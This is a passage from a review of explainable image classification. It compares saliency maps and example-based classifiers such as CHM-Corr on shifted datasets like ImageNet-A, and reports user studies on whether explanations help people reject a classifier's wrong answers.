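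More recent work supports the idea that odd-looking heatmaps make people distrust a classifier in general. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated an image classifier's accuracy. Researchers can test whether people benefit from a heatmap's content by varying how correct it is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with a simulated time-series classifier, whose heatmaps overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Using this design with photographs would require planting a cue in them so that the decisive region is known.

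Users of a real system can often also use the classifier's own confidence as a warning sign. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether saliency maps help detect errors beyond what confidence already reveals. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital and two others. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on a marked region of the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUROC. For one of the networks, the link between a well-placed map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals.

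This test involved no human readers, who might notice things that a single score misses. But Folke and colleagues didn't show their participants the classifier's confidence, so we can't tell from their experiment whether maps would help people beyond what confidence scores provide. Confidence is also an imperfect guide on ImageNet-A, where networks can give wrong answers with very high confidence.

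### An ibex against the sky

Some classifiers use example images to reach their decision, instead of adding them afterwards as an explanation. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) starts with a simple version called kNN. It uses ResNet-50 features to find the 20 training images most similar to the photograph as a whole, and answers with their most common label. It labelled an ibex, a wild goat, as "parachute" because the photograph had the clouds and blue sky of many parachute pictures.

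Their two improved classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, compare patches:

1. They take the 50 most similar training images from kNN.
2. They divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid and match patches of the photograph to patches of the training image.
3. They score each training image by its five best pairs of patches.
4. They sort the 50 images by this score and let the top 20 vote.

The five pairs also serve as the explanation. CHM-Corr matched the ibex mostly to parts of other ibexes and labelled it correctly.

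That is a single picture, and the design does not force the patches to lie on the object. The first step still uses the whole image, so if the sky leads it to shortlist only parachutes, the second step cannot choose ibex. A patch's features also come from a late layer and can contain information about its surroundings. In a test on birds, CHM-Corr was more accurate with five patches it selected itself (83.3%) than with patches at five annotated body parts (81.5%), and Nguyen and colleagues note that the selected patches may include background.

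They tested the classifiers on four shifted datasets: artworks from ImageNet-R, sketches, photographs with small misleading pixel changes (DAmageNet), and photographs with a round sticker designed to make a network classify the image as a toaster. A separate, small test in the appendix uses 5,000 images from ImageNet-A.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
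| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 36.2% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% | 25.6% |
| DAmageNet | 5.9% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Toaster sticker | 55.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-A, 5,000 images | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Patch matching scored 1.3 to 4.8 points higher than ResNet-50 on the four main datasets, though most of the gain on images with the sticker came from kNN alone. On ImageNet-A, EMD-Corr recognized about 25 of 5,000 photographs. The gain there should have been much larger if clouds and sky were the main problem and patch matching solved it. The classifiers use ResNet-50's features and inherit nearly all of its mistakes.

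Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well people reject wrong answers. Unlike the participants in the ImageNet-A experiment, these people saw the classifier's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Half of the answers were wrong. On birds, the results were:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 41.2% | 89.9% |
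| CHM-Corr | 53.5% | 86.0% |

People who saw kNN's examples rejected only 33.2% of wrong answers, fewer than people who saw no explanation. The nearest training images look like the photograph even when the label is wrong, so they can make a mistake seem convincing.

CHM-Corr's users caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct answers. Their odds of rejecting an answer were about 1.6 times as high as without explanations when the answer was wrong and 1.4 times as high when it was right, so a good part of the improvement may again come from greater suspicion of all answers. For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, people with these rejection rates would judge about 81% of answers correctly with CHM-Corr's explanations and 83% without any. The groups also judged different classifiers on different images, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

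On everyday objects from ImageNet, people without explanations did best. They judged 81.6% of the answers correctly, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for users of the three example-based classifiers, and they were also better at spotting wrong answers. Most people know the objects in ImageNet-A, so this test is closer to it than the test on birds is.

Better-chosen examples may still help people detect errors without making them distrust everything. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours selected using important features. People who saw the selected neighbours rated wrong classifications as less correct on average (2.49 instead of 2.83), but their ratings of right classifications hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). General suspicion should have lowered both ratings. But the comparison is with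 ordinary neighbours, which are a weak standard if they can do worse than no explanation, as they did on birds.
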